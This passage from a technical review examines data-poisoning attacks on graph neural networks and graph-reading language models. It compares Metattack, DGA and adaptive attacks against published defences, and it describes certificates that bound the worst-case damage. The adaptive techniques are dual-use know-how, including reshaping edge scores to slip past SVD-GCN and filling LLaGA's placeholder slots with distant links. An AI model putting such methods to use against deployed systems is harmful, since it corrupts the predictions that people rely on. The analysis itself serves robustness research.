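DGA computes one set of scores and uses it for any number of changes, so its running time doesn't depend on the budget. Its speed advantage is therefore smaller when the budget is small. With a 1% budget on Cora, Meta-Self took 33 seconds and DGA-FOA took 15.

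The timings also leave out tuning. Liu and colleagues ran the other attacks with default settings but chose DGA's from a grid, which had 1,500 combinations for the first-order version on Cora. Trying them all at 15 seconds each would take over six hours, though Liu and colleagues don't report how many they tried.

Every victim model was retrained from scratch on the poisoned graph to test the attacks. The next table shows a GCN's accuracy (%) under a 5% attack budget.

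| Network | Clean | DICE | Meta-Self | DGA-FOA | DGA-FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.8 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Cora | 83.6 | 81.5 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| PolBlogs | 95.0 | 86.9 | 76.4 | 87.0 | 87.6 |

The paper says DGA performs nearly as well as the best existing attacks. That is fair for Citeseer, but on PolBlogs DGA did less than half as much damage as Meta-Self and no more than DICE's random changes. DGA did better on the citation networks with small budgets. Changing 1% of Cora's edges with DGA-FOA lowered accuracy to 79.9%, compared with 82.1% with Meta-Self.

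On Cora, Meta-Self took about 0.7 seconds per edge at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%. This is consistent with the formulas for Metattack, which give a fixed time per chosen edge. If the time per edge grows with N², a 5% budget on Pubmed would take about a day on the same GPU, assuming the attack fitted in memory.

Memory use fits the formula less well. One dense matrix for Cora's 2,485 nodes takes 25 MB, so the 22 GB that Meta-Self used could hold nearly 900 of them. Memory use rose steadily with the budget, from 7.4 GB at 1% to 14.7 GB at 3%. That is about 72 MB per changed edge on Cora, or three dense matrices, and the other two networks show increases of three to four matrices per edge. The algorithm does not require this growth, since an attacker can discard each round's calculations before starting the next. The most likely explanation is that the software kept old matrices or did not release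 the memory they had used. Much of DGA's reported memory saving may therefore come from how Metattack was implemented rather than from the mathematics.

A-Meta-Self used less memory than Meta-Self, as expected, but took two to four times as long. This may be because it computes a separate adjacency gradient at each training step, whereas Meta-Self computes the whole gradient in one backward pass.

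DGA does not solve the memory problem for large graphs. It samples a sparse graph in each round but still keeps a score for every pair of nodes, and on ogbn-arxiv the scores alone would take 115 GB. Liu and colleagues say the method extends easily to large graphs if the surrogate trains on sampled neighbourhoods, but they leave this to future work, and the largest graph they tested was Cora.

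## Do the attacks still work on other models and against defences?

An attacker chooses edges by their effect on a surrogate, but the attack's success depends on the damage to the victim. Metattack's first tests gave uneven results on models other than the GCN. Defended models are harder to attack this way because they have parts that ordinary surrogates lack, such as a filter that deletes suspicious edges before training.

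### How a victim differs from its surrogate

Even an undefended GCN differs from the surrogates described so far. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) started from a GCN with a ReLU, 16 hidden units and dropout, which switches off half the hidden values at random during training. It trained for up to 3,000 steps, stopping early after 50 without improvement on the validation nodes. Metattack's usual surrogate is linear and always trains for 100 steps, while a ridge surrogate is solved directly for the minimum of a different loss.

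The victim model's owner may also change its settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the GCN for accuracy and robustness, and settled on 64 hidden units, no dropout and twice the weight penalty. The tuned network was substantially more robust, with the same basic architecture and training data.

A different data split can matter as much. When labels are scarce, Metattack places most of its changes around labelled nodes, which makes sense only if the victim trains on those nodes. If the victim trains on different labelled nodes, or many more of them, the attacker may have corrupted the wrong part of the graph.

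### What a fair test holds constant

Two attacks are comparable only if they use the same budget, constraints, graph version and data split. The victim models also need equal tuning, as the label-flipping experiments by Lingam and colleagues showed. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both the undefended GCN and the defences, several of which did poorly with their published settings.

Testing a poisoned graph also requires retraining the victim model several times with different random seeds. An early attack on one defence, ProGNN, worked only if the victim was trained with the same seed as the attacker's model. Testing with that seed alone would have made the attack look successful.

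Retraining many victims on a single poisoned graph averages out the victims' randomness, but the graph still reflects one surrogate, one split and one run of the attack. If many papers reuse that graph, researchers can end up designing defences against its particular edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues say researchers commonly find a property that separates harmful edges from clean ones, often by studying only Nettack's edges, and then build a filter based on it. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose edges that pass it.

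### Building an attack around a defence

An adaptive attack takes the victim's defence into account. Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven that covered the main strategies. They assumed an attacker who knows the model, its weights, the data and every defensive measure. Few real attackers know that much, but they wanted to find out how badly each model could fail.

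For global poisoning, they ran Metattack and Meta-PGD, which both differentiate through the defended model's own training. Meta-PGD, which they developed, combines the meta-gradient with the relaxed search that Xu and colleagues used. It updates all pairs of nodes together, using a meta-gradient from training simulated on the relaxed graph, and picks the final edges from 100 random draws. Unlike Metattack, it can reverse earlier choices, and it was often the stronger attack.

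Most of the defences needed some changes to the attack before it could get useful gradients.

| Defence | How it works | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with few shared features | None for gradient attacks; Nettack skips edges that the filter would remove |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation | Favours edges that survive the approximation |
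| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | Drops a loss term that has no usable derivative |
| GRAND | Blanks out random nodes' features and rewards consistent predictions | Simulates one random version per step and fixes the seed |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Keeps gradients for edges that the defence filters out |
| RGCN | Represents nodes by normal distributions | Enlarges a tiny constant to keep the calculation stable |
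| Soft-Median-GDC | Averages neighbours in a way that discounts outliers | Measures distances to all nodes, so that absent edges have gradients |

These simplifications apply only while the attacker searches for edges. For the final test, the researchers retrained the complete defence on the poisoned graph.

SVD-GCN needed the most mathematical change. It keeps only the r main eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, which removes many of Nettack's edges. Differentiating through this step gives very unstable gradients. The attack therefore leaves the approximation of the clean graph fixed and estimates how much of each new edge would survive:

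LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W.

LRA is the low-rank approximation, δA contains the attacker's changes, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. If P is the matrix that projects onto the r eigenvectors, the weight for an edge between i and j is

W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj)/2.

A weight near 1 means the edge should pass through almost unchanged, while a weight near 0 means the defence should remove it. Adding the log of this weight, log W_ij, to Nettack's score for each edge can adapt the attack to the defence. An edge with a weight of 0.05 then loses about 3 points, so the greedy search no longer uses its budget on it. The approximation assumes that the eigenvectors hardly rotate when the graph changes, which Mujkanovic and colleagues found to be roughly true in practice.

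ProGNN and GRAND took more trial and error to attack. Meta-PGD quickly stalled against ProGNN unless it started from a graph from a successful attack on an ordinary GCN. That starting point wasn't good enough for GRAND, so the attack had to start with the changes found for ProGNN. A failed adaptive attack is therefore hard to interpret, because the defence might be robust or the search might have got stuck.

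A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Researchers who propose a defence could reasonably do this much work to test it.

The study leaves two gaps for poisoning. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers built the poisoned graphs against fixed weights and then retrained the victim models, so none of those attacks used a meta-gradient. They also excluded adversarial training, in which the defender trains on altered graphs. An adaptive poisoner would have to differentiate through all the attacks the defender runs during training, which takes a lot of computation.

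### How much robustness disappears

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the seven defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer, using five splits with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. At each budget, the researchers kept whichever attack did the most damage, including attacks designed for other models.

They summarised the global results with a single score. If c(b) is the victim's accuracy with budget b, and a is the accuracy of a network that uses only node features, the score is

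∫₀^b₀ (c(b) − a) db,

where b₀ is the budget at which the victim's accuracy falls to a. Beyond that point, the owner would do better to ignore the graph. The researchers scaled the score so that 0% matches the features-only network and 100% means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they used the ordinary area under the accuracy curve.

Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks designed for an undefended GCN. The average covers poisoning and evasion, and global and single-node attacks, so it does not measure poisoning alone. A 40% lower score also does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. For example, an attack might lower accuracy linearly from 85% to the features-only level of 60% by changing 10% of the edges. A stronger attack that did the same with 6% of the edges would cut the score by 40%. With 5% of the edges changed, accuracy would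 be 64.2% under the stronger attack instead of 72.5%.

Almost half of the defences were less robust than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported. SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy below 24% on Cora-ML when the attacker could change only 2% of the edges (about 100 edges).

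The comparison may still overstate how robust the defences are relative to the GCN. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. Many researchers have worked on attacking GCNs, but the adaptive attacks on these defences were new, and better ones might do more damage. The main results also come from two small citation networks, and how well a defence worked depended on the network.

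Different defences were vulnerable to different edge changes. Adding links to high-degree nodes was particularly effective against SVD-GCN. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, whereas about four-fifths of Meta-Self's changes against a linear GCN were additions. A graph that Metattack poisoned with its usual surrogate therefore hardly tests the weaknesses of these three defences.

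Tests of attack transfer between models on Cora-ML support this. The researchers took the strongest global attacks on each of eight models (the seven defences and the GCN) and tried them on the others. In 15 of 16 cases, counting poisoning and evasion separately, the most damaging attack on a model was the one designed for it. Graphs made to attack ProGNN also considerably damaged several other models. For poisoning, the more damaging of the ProGNN and RGCN graphs was nearly always close to the strongest transferred attack.

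The researchers released their collection of poisoned graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of the graphs is not robust, but one that keeps it on all of them could still fail badly against other attacks. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed the test without the graphs made for it. Even when a transferred attack succeeds, it doesn't measure a model's worst case, because an attack built for that model might do much more damage. Certificates instead prove that no attack within a budget can succeed.

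In the same experiments, meta-gradient attacks on the victim almost always beat attacks built against fixed weights for global poisoning, and Metattack or Meta-PGD was usually strongest. Mujkanovic and colleagues also say that alternating between updating the graph and the weights, as the min-max attack does, was weaker than transferring an evasion attack. This makes it less likely that the min-max attack's strength came from its weight updates.

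### Graph networks with language-model features

Newer victims differ from the surrogate in their features as well as their architecture. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tests graph networks whose node features come from language models instead of simple word counts or word vectors. It combines eight ways of producing the features with three networks, giving 24 victims. The networks are a GCN, a GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) and GraphSAGE (which processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours'). The researchers retrained each victim on the poisoned graphs and averaged the results over five random seeds.

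All the structural attacks were transferred, so none was adapted to the model it was tested on. The four networks were Cora, Pubmed, a sample of Amazon products that customers bought together (Ogbn-products), and a sample of computer science papers from 2023 onwards (Tape-arxiv23). Again, 10% of the nodes were used for training and 10% for validation.

The next table gives the accuracy (%) of a GCN before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. The clean figures are calculated from the relative drops that the study reports. For each network, the language-model columns give results for the features with the highest accuracy after the attack. These features came from E5-Large, a text-embedding model, on Cora and from TAPE on the other networks. TAPE prompts GPT-3.5 to explain each text, then fine-tunes a smaller model to turn the text and explanation into features.

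| Network | Simple features, clean | Simple features, attacked | Language-model features, clean | Language-model features, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 74.6 | 84.4 | 80.6 |
| Pubmed | 86.2 | 74.1 | 93.1 | 84.9 |
| Ogbn-products | 66.0 | 63.8 | 85.8 | 84.3 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 74.5 | 71.3 |

The language-model features reduce the damage on every network, but more than half of their lead after the attack already existed on the clean graph. On Ogbn-products, for example, they led by 19.9 points before the attack and 20.5 points after it.

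Nettack gives clearer evidence of a robustness gain. Here the researchers attacked nodes with more than ten neighbours and allowed up to five changes per node. On Cora, the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy on these nodes from about 85% to 58.2% with simple features, and from about 85% to 67.6% with the best language-model features. On Pubmed, it fell from about 90% to 70.9% and 84.8% respectively. Better clean accuracy can't explain much of these differences. (These results aren't comparable with Metattack's, which cover the whole test set.)

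One non-targeted comparison includes both a fixed-weight attack, PGA, and a meta-gradient attack, Metattack. PGA, the partial-graph attack that reuses graphs built for evasion, lowered the accuracy of the GCN with simple features to 71.9% on Cora, compared with 74.6% for Metattack, apparently with the same budget. On Pubmed, PGA had no effect, while Metattack lowered accuracy by 12 points. Metattack also did more damage on the other two networks, so modelling retraining helped on three of the four, though the two attacks also differ in how they choose nodes.

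GraphSAGE lost the least accuracy overall. With TAPE features on Pubmed, Metattack reduced its accuracy by 0.4%, to 94.1%, compared with a relative drop of 8.8% for the GCN. GraphSAGE may be more robust because it keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' features. It may also do well because it is less similar than the GCN to Metattack's usual surrogate, a linearised GCN. Testing an attack that differentiates through GraphSAGE's training could distinguish the two explanations.

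These attacks also seem to have been fairly weak. The GCN with simple features still reached 74.6% accuracy with 20% of Cora's edges changed, whereas in Li and colleagues' study, Metattack brought a GCN down to 71.6% by changing only 10%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of Cora and different GCN settings. Still, the results show only that language-model features help against these transferred attacks.

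### Language models that read graphs

In some newer systems, the language model makes the prediction itself. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* tests LLaGA, which converts the nodes around a target into a fixed-length sequence, and GraphPrompter, which encodes the graph with a GAT. Their language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama2-7B, stay frozen. A small network called a projector turns the graph data into input for the language model, and the researchers retrained this projector on each poisoned graph.

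The researchers ran Nettack and Metattack in the same test. They made Nettack a global attack by applying it to each node in turn and combining the results. Both attacks could change 10% of the edges, and neither was adapted to the victim it was transferred to. The table gives accuracy as a fraction, averaged over three runs.

| Model and network | Clean | Nettack, poisoning | Metattack, poisoning | Nettack, evasion | Metattack, evasion |
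|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| LLaGA, Citeseer | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaGA, Pubmed | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GraphPrompter, Pubmed | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Metattack was at least as damaging as Nettack in every row. Under poisoning, though, only LLaGA on Cora shows a difference clearly larger than the variation between runs.

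More surprisingly, retraining undid most of the damage, whereas in the 2019 experiments with a GCN it had caused nearly all of it. On Cora, LLaGA trained on the clean graph fell to 0.44 on the altered graph, and retraining brought it back to 0.79. Metattack had simulated the training of a surrogate, and the simulated effect did not carry over well to the training of a projector.

The study attributes the small poisoning losses to robust representations and the extra context from the language model. That can't be the whole explanation, because evasion attacks halved accuracy on Cora even with the same language model. The data split may also matter. These models were trained on 60% of the nodes, and with similarly large training sets, the same attack budget lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' GCN by only 4 to 8 points. LLaGA's loss of 10 points on Cora is no smaller, so it doesn't show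 that LLaGA is more robust than a GCN.

The researchers also designed an attack around LLaGA's architecture. When a node has too few neighbours, LLaGA fills the gaps in its sequence with placeholders, so the attacker adds links to distant, high-degree nodes to fill those places instead. After retraining, the strongest version lowered LLaGA's accuracy on Pubmed to 0.81, compared with 0.89 for Metattack. The two were almost equal on Citeseer, and Metattack did slightly more damage on Cora. This attack is adapted to how LLaGA turns a graph into a sequence but does not model how the projector retrains, so it probably isn't the worst case either.

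The study's proposed defence, GaLGuard, uses GPT-4 Turbo to correct altered text, removes edges between dissimilar nodes, and adds GNNGuard or a version of it. Against Metattack, it raised the accuracy of the poisoned GraphPrompter from 0.85 to 0.89 on Pubmed and from 0.65 to 0.68 on Citeseer. But Mujkanovic and colleagues had already found ways around both GNNGuard and a similar edge filter.

None of these three studies includes a closed-form attack, so they don't show whether edges chosen with a ridge formula would transfer better or worse than Metattack's, or how well such an attack would work if the attacker adapted it to a defence.

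## Can the nested problem be solved exactly?

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. When Peng and Xu lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 73.8% by changing 5% of the edges, they showed that the worst-case accuracy for that model and budget is 73.8% or lower. A certificate gives an upper bound on the damage by proving that no attack within the budget can change a given prediction. If both apply to the same model and budget, the true worst case lies between the two bounds.

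An exact certificate determines the true worst case, so it certifies every prediction that no attack could change. An incomplete certificate is safe but can fail to certify some of these predictions. Exact certification against poisoning requires solving the whole bi-level problem, including training, and proving that the solution is optimal. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* does this for label flips with LabelCert, a method that applies to very wide networks.

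### From a wide network to a kernel machine

The method relies on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one entry for each pair of nodes:

Q_ij = E[∇_θ f_i · ∇_θ f_j].

Here f_i is the network's score for node i, and E is the average over random starting weights. The entry measures how much a small training step that raises node j's score would also raise node i's. In an ordinary network, the entry changes as the weights change. Each weight needs to change less when the layers are wider, and in an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant throughout training. The outcome then depends only on the kernel, the labels and the training loss.

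LabelCert assumes two classes, with labels y_i of +1 and −1, and a soft-margin loss:

Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i f_i) + (1/2C) ‖W‖²,

where W contains the last layer's weights and C sets the strength of the penalty. A labelled node adds nothing to the sum once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. An infinitely wide network trained with this loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, that uses Q as its kernel. The score of a test node t is

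f_t = Σ_i y_i α_i Q_ti,

where α_i, a number between 0 and C, is the influence of labelled node i. Finding these numbers is a convex problem, and although several sets of α may solve it, they all give the same predictions.

Training with the soft-margin loss has no closed-form solution like the one Lingam and colleagues used with squared error, so LabelCert uses the optimality conditions of the training problem instead.

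### Replacing training with conditions a solver can check

The conditions depend on each labelled node's margin, y_i f_i. If the margin is above 1, α_i must be 0. If it is below 1, α_i must be C. If it is exactly 1, α_i can take any value from 0 to C. Because the training problem is convex, any α that meets these conditions at every labelled node solves it. The attacker's problem can therefore include the conditions as constraints in place of the training problem, which leaves only one level.

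Mei and Zhu had already reduced the nested problem to one level for SVMs in 2015, but they searched for an attack with a gradient method, which can stop before reaching the worst case. LabelCert rewrites the one-level problem so that a solver can find the worst case and prove that it has done so.

The reformulation involves no approximation. Each labelled node gets three binary variables. One records whether the attacker flips the label, and the other two record which of the three conditions applies. The problem also contains products of labels and influences, such as ỹ_i α_i, where ỹ_i is the label after the attack. Since ỹ_i is either +1 or −1, the product is either α_i or −α_i, and a few linear inequalities can select the right one.

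The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which every constraint is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. A solver splits the problem into cases by fixing some of the 0/1 variables. For each case, it calculates an upper limit on the damage any solution could do, and it discards the case if that limit is no higher than the damage from an attack it has already found. When no cases remain, the solver has the most damaging flips and a proof that no other set of flips does more damage.

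In the six-document example, suppose that a, b and q have labels and C is 1. Each document's smoothed feature is −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2, and the kernel is the product of two documents' features. (LabelCert works with any kernel.) With the correct labels, the target t has a score of −1 and is assigned to class 1. Flipping any one of the three labels does not change the score, because the other two labels outweigh the false one. Flipping two labels raises the score to +1 and changes the prediction. The prediction for t is therefore certifiably robust to one flip but not to two.

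### What the exact answers show

LabelCert can certify each test node separately or all of them together. Separate certificates let the attacker choose different label flips for each node, while a collective certificate allows only one set of flips for the whole test set. The collective version is closer to real poisoning because the victim trains only once.

The main experiments used two-class graphs with ten labelled nodes per class. Several were subsets of larger datasets, including one with the two largest classes of Cora-ML (1,245 nodes and 2,500 edges). The table gives collective results for infinitely wide neural networks with one hidden layer, measured as the percentage of test predictions that stay unchanged under the worst set of flips. The test set was a random sample of 50 unlabelled nodes, and the figures are averages over five splits.

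| Flips among 20 labels | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, linearised GCN | PolBlogs, GCN | PolBlogs, linearised GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 73.2 | 95.6 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 42.4 | 89.6 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 68.4 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

On PolBlogs, two label flips can change more than half of the GCN's predictions but only about a tenth of the linearised GCN's. Both figures are exact, so a weak attack can't explain the difference. Evidently, a linearised surrogate's worst case can be very different from the GCN's, at least for label flips and infinite width. On Cora-ML, the two models differ by less than the variation between splits.

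The paper leaves open why the figures level off between about three and six flips. One possible explanation is that a few flips can push almost every node into the same class. Nodes the model had already put in that class keep their predictions, and changing those would require flips in the opposite direction. This would also fit the results of the separate certificates. With four flips on Cora-ML, they could not guarantee any prediction by any of the graph networks, although any one set of four flips left more than 40% of the predictions by the networks compared unchanged.

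Results with more classes were weaker. On the six-class version of Citeseer, with 120 labels, the GCN's accuracy was 66.0%. Only 10.7% of the test nodes were both correctly classified and certifiably robust to one flip, and none were robust to two. For the linearised GCN, the figures were 35.3% and 9.3%. Each node is certified separately, so these results don't mean that one flip could cut the GCN's overall accuracy to 10.7%.

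### How far the solver can go

The number of 0/1 variables largely determines how long the solver takes. With 20 labels and two classes, a separate certificate needs 60 such variables, and the solver took between a few seconds and a few minutes. A collective certificate for 50 test nodes needs 110 variables, and on the two-class Cora-ML the solver took 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, up to three days.

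The exact multi-class certificate needs 2,165 variables on Citeseer, where it took up to half an hour per node. On the seven-class Cora-ML, it didn't finish in a reasonable time. A relaxed version, which lets the attacker choose separate flips for each class's classifier, took about 20 minutes per node on Cora-ML and up to six hours in some cases. On Citeseer, its results were within 0.7 points of the exact ones.

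According to the paper, checking every set of flips is infeasible beyond one or two flips. That seems too pessimistic for the two-class experiments, where twenty labels have only 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations. At a few milliseconds per SVM, a computer could train on all of them in about an hour. The solver's advantage is clearer on Citeseer, where six flips among 120 labels allow about 57 trillion combinations.

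The guarantee is also weaker for narrow networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its scores differ from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with high probability. This factor falls slowly, from 0.69 for 16 units to 0.09 for 10,000, and nobody has worked out the constant. The certificate therefore can't guarantee anything about a particular GCN with 16 hidden units. Such a GCN also usually trains with cross-entropy rather than the SVM's loss. The certificate fixes C as well, so it doesn't cover an owner who chooses a new value after the attack.

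### Why feature changes are harder

The kernel depends only on the graph and the features, so it changes when an attacker alters features but not when they flip labels. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of a changing kernel with a method called QPCert, which LabelCert later built on.

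QPCert uses the same SVM and optimality conditions, but its products have the form α_j Q̃_ij, where Q̃ is the kernel after the attack. Both factors can vary continuously, so linear inequalities cannot represent the product exactly. QPCert instead calculates the lowest and highest values each kernel entry could reach within the attacker's budget and lets the solver choose any value in that range.

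This makes the attacker stronger than a real one could be. Changing one node's features changes many kernel entries together, but the solver can set each entry separately to whichever end of its range does the most damage. The resulting kernel might not correspond to any real set of features. A prediction is safe if even this attacker can't change it, but it may still be safe if the attacker can, so the certificate is incomplete.

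Gosch and colleagues tested how tight the certificate is by attacking the same SVM with a gradient method that differentiates through its training. The attack's results were close to the certificate's bound for small feature changes but further from it for larger ones. The gap comes from a loose bound, a weak attack, or both.

QPCert's guarantees are still useful. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, it certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node. Many other poisoning certificates assume the attacker can change the attacked examples arbitrarily, so they could guarantee nothing in this setting.

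### Why edge changes are harder still

For a linearised GCN with two averaging steps, the neural tangent kernel is

Q = 2 Â²X Xᵀ(Â²)ᵀ,

which is twice the table of products between the nodes' smoothed features. The features enter only through XXᵀ, so QPCert can bound the entries of that matrix and carry the bounds through the rest of the formula. The normalised adjacency matrix Â appears four times, and a single new edge changes several of its entries.

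An exact program would therefore have to multiply several 0/1 edge variables together, include the square roots from the normalisation, and multiply the result by the unknown α. A GCN with a ReLU adds further nonlinear functions. Gosch and colleagues leave structural changes as an open problem.

### Avoiding the nested problem with a vote

Robustness to edge changes is easier to certify if the defender trains a different kind of model. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) present self-training graph partition aggregation (ST-GPA), which divides the edges or labels into k separate parts, trains one network on each part, and lets the networks vote on every prediction.

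A hash function, which turns data into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number, assigns each edge to a part using only the features of its two end nodes, and each label using its node's features. The attacker is assumed not to change the features, so changing one edge or label affects only one part and at most one vote. The guarantee allows for the worst possible vote, so it doesn't require predicting how a network will respond to training on poisoned data.

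Suppose class c wins with n_c votes. The prediction can't change as long as the number of poisoned edges or labels is at most

⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c]))/2⌋.

The brackets round down, and the term 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if c′ has a lower class number than c, because the lower number wins a tie. The formula divides by two because each changed vote can take a vote from the winner and give it to a rival. If 50 of 80 networks vote for class 3, 20 for class 1 and 10 for other classes, the prediction is safe against 14 changes. After 15, classes 1 and 3 could tie at 35 votes each, and class 1 would win.

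If an attack changes both edges and labels, the defender divides both, and the limit applies to the total number of changes. Moving an edge counts as two changes because it removes one edge and adds another.

### Why a graph is hard to divide

Dividing the training data into more parts allows stronger guarantees, because k networks can never guarantee a prediction against more than k/2 changes. Image datasets are large enough to divide into many parts. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, earlier work used 1,000 parts and certified 50% accuracy against 392 label flips.

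Graph datasets have far fewer labels. If 40% of Cora-ML's nodes are labeled, dividing them into 281 parts leaves each part with four labels for seven classes. Even with 80 parts, the vote was about 40% accurate on clean data, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN trained on all the data.

Dividing the graph also leaves each part with few edges. Splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 50 parts gives each part about 160 edges for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes in a part have no neighbours. With more than about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than a simple neural network that ignores edges. That network had an accuracy of 74.0%, and no edge attack can affect it, so a guarantee against edge changes is only worthwhile if it gives a higher accuracy.

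Gosch and colleagues tested an earlier partition method, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), against edge changes. Its certified accuracy was below that of the network without edges on every dataset they tried.

ST-GPA fills in the missing data. For labels, it first runs label propagation within each part and keeps the 50 most confident guesses per class. It then trains a network on these and uses the network's predictions to add more labels. For edges, it trains a network on the sparse part and links pairs of nodes that the network confidently puts in the same class. A second network, trained on the denser graph, produces the part's vote. Each part generates its own additions, so a poisoned edge or label still can't affect another part.

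This raised the vote's clean accuracy on Cora-ML to about 80% when dividing labels, 76% when dividing edges, and 67% when dividing both. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the attack budget grew. The method depends on linked nodes tending to share a class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

Gosch and colleagues also compared ST-GPA with LabelCert on the two-class Cora-ML. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

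| Labels changed | ST-GPA | LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 68.7 ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2 ± 1.4 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

An incomplete certificate can guarantee more robustness than an exact one here because the two apply to different models. LabelCert computes the exact robustness of one wide network, while ST-GPA computes a lower bound on the robustness of a vote that the defender designed to be robust.

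ST-GPA also handles larger label sets. It certified robustness to label flips on ogbn-arxiv, where training took about 41 seconds per part on one older GPU. Its edge certificate doesn't scale to that graph because each part needs too many added edges.

### Which models the guarantees cover

| Method | Attacker changes | Model covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelCert | Labels | SVM with a fixed kernel, or an infinitely wide network with soft-margin loss | Exact |
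| QPCert | Node features | The same kinds of model | Lower limit |
| ST-GPA | Labels, edges or both | The vote of k separately trained networks | Lower limit |

Only ST-GPA covers the edge changes that Metattack makes, and the usual budget of 5% of edges is close to the most it can handle. With 800 parts, it can't guarantee any prediction against more than 400 changes, and 5% of Cora-ML's edges is 399. A guarantee against 399 changes would need at least 799 of the 800 networks to agree.

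Gosch and colleagues tested an 800-part vote on edges selected with Meta-PGD to attack an ordinary GCN, and the attack had little effect. This is weak evidence about the vote's worst case, because the attack wasn't adapted to the vote. An adaptive attacker would have to account for how the defender divides the edges and trains hundreds of networks, and Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to do this.

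None of the three papers measures how close Metattack comes to the most damaging set of edge changes for an ordinary GCN. LabelCert finds a true optimum, but only for label flips. ST-GPA's lower limit applies to the vote, so it can't be paired with an attack's result on a single GCN.
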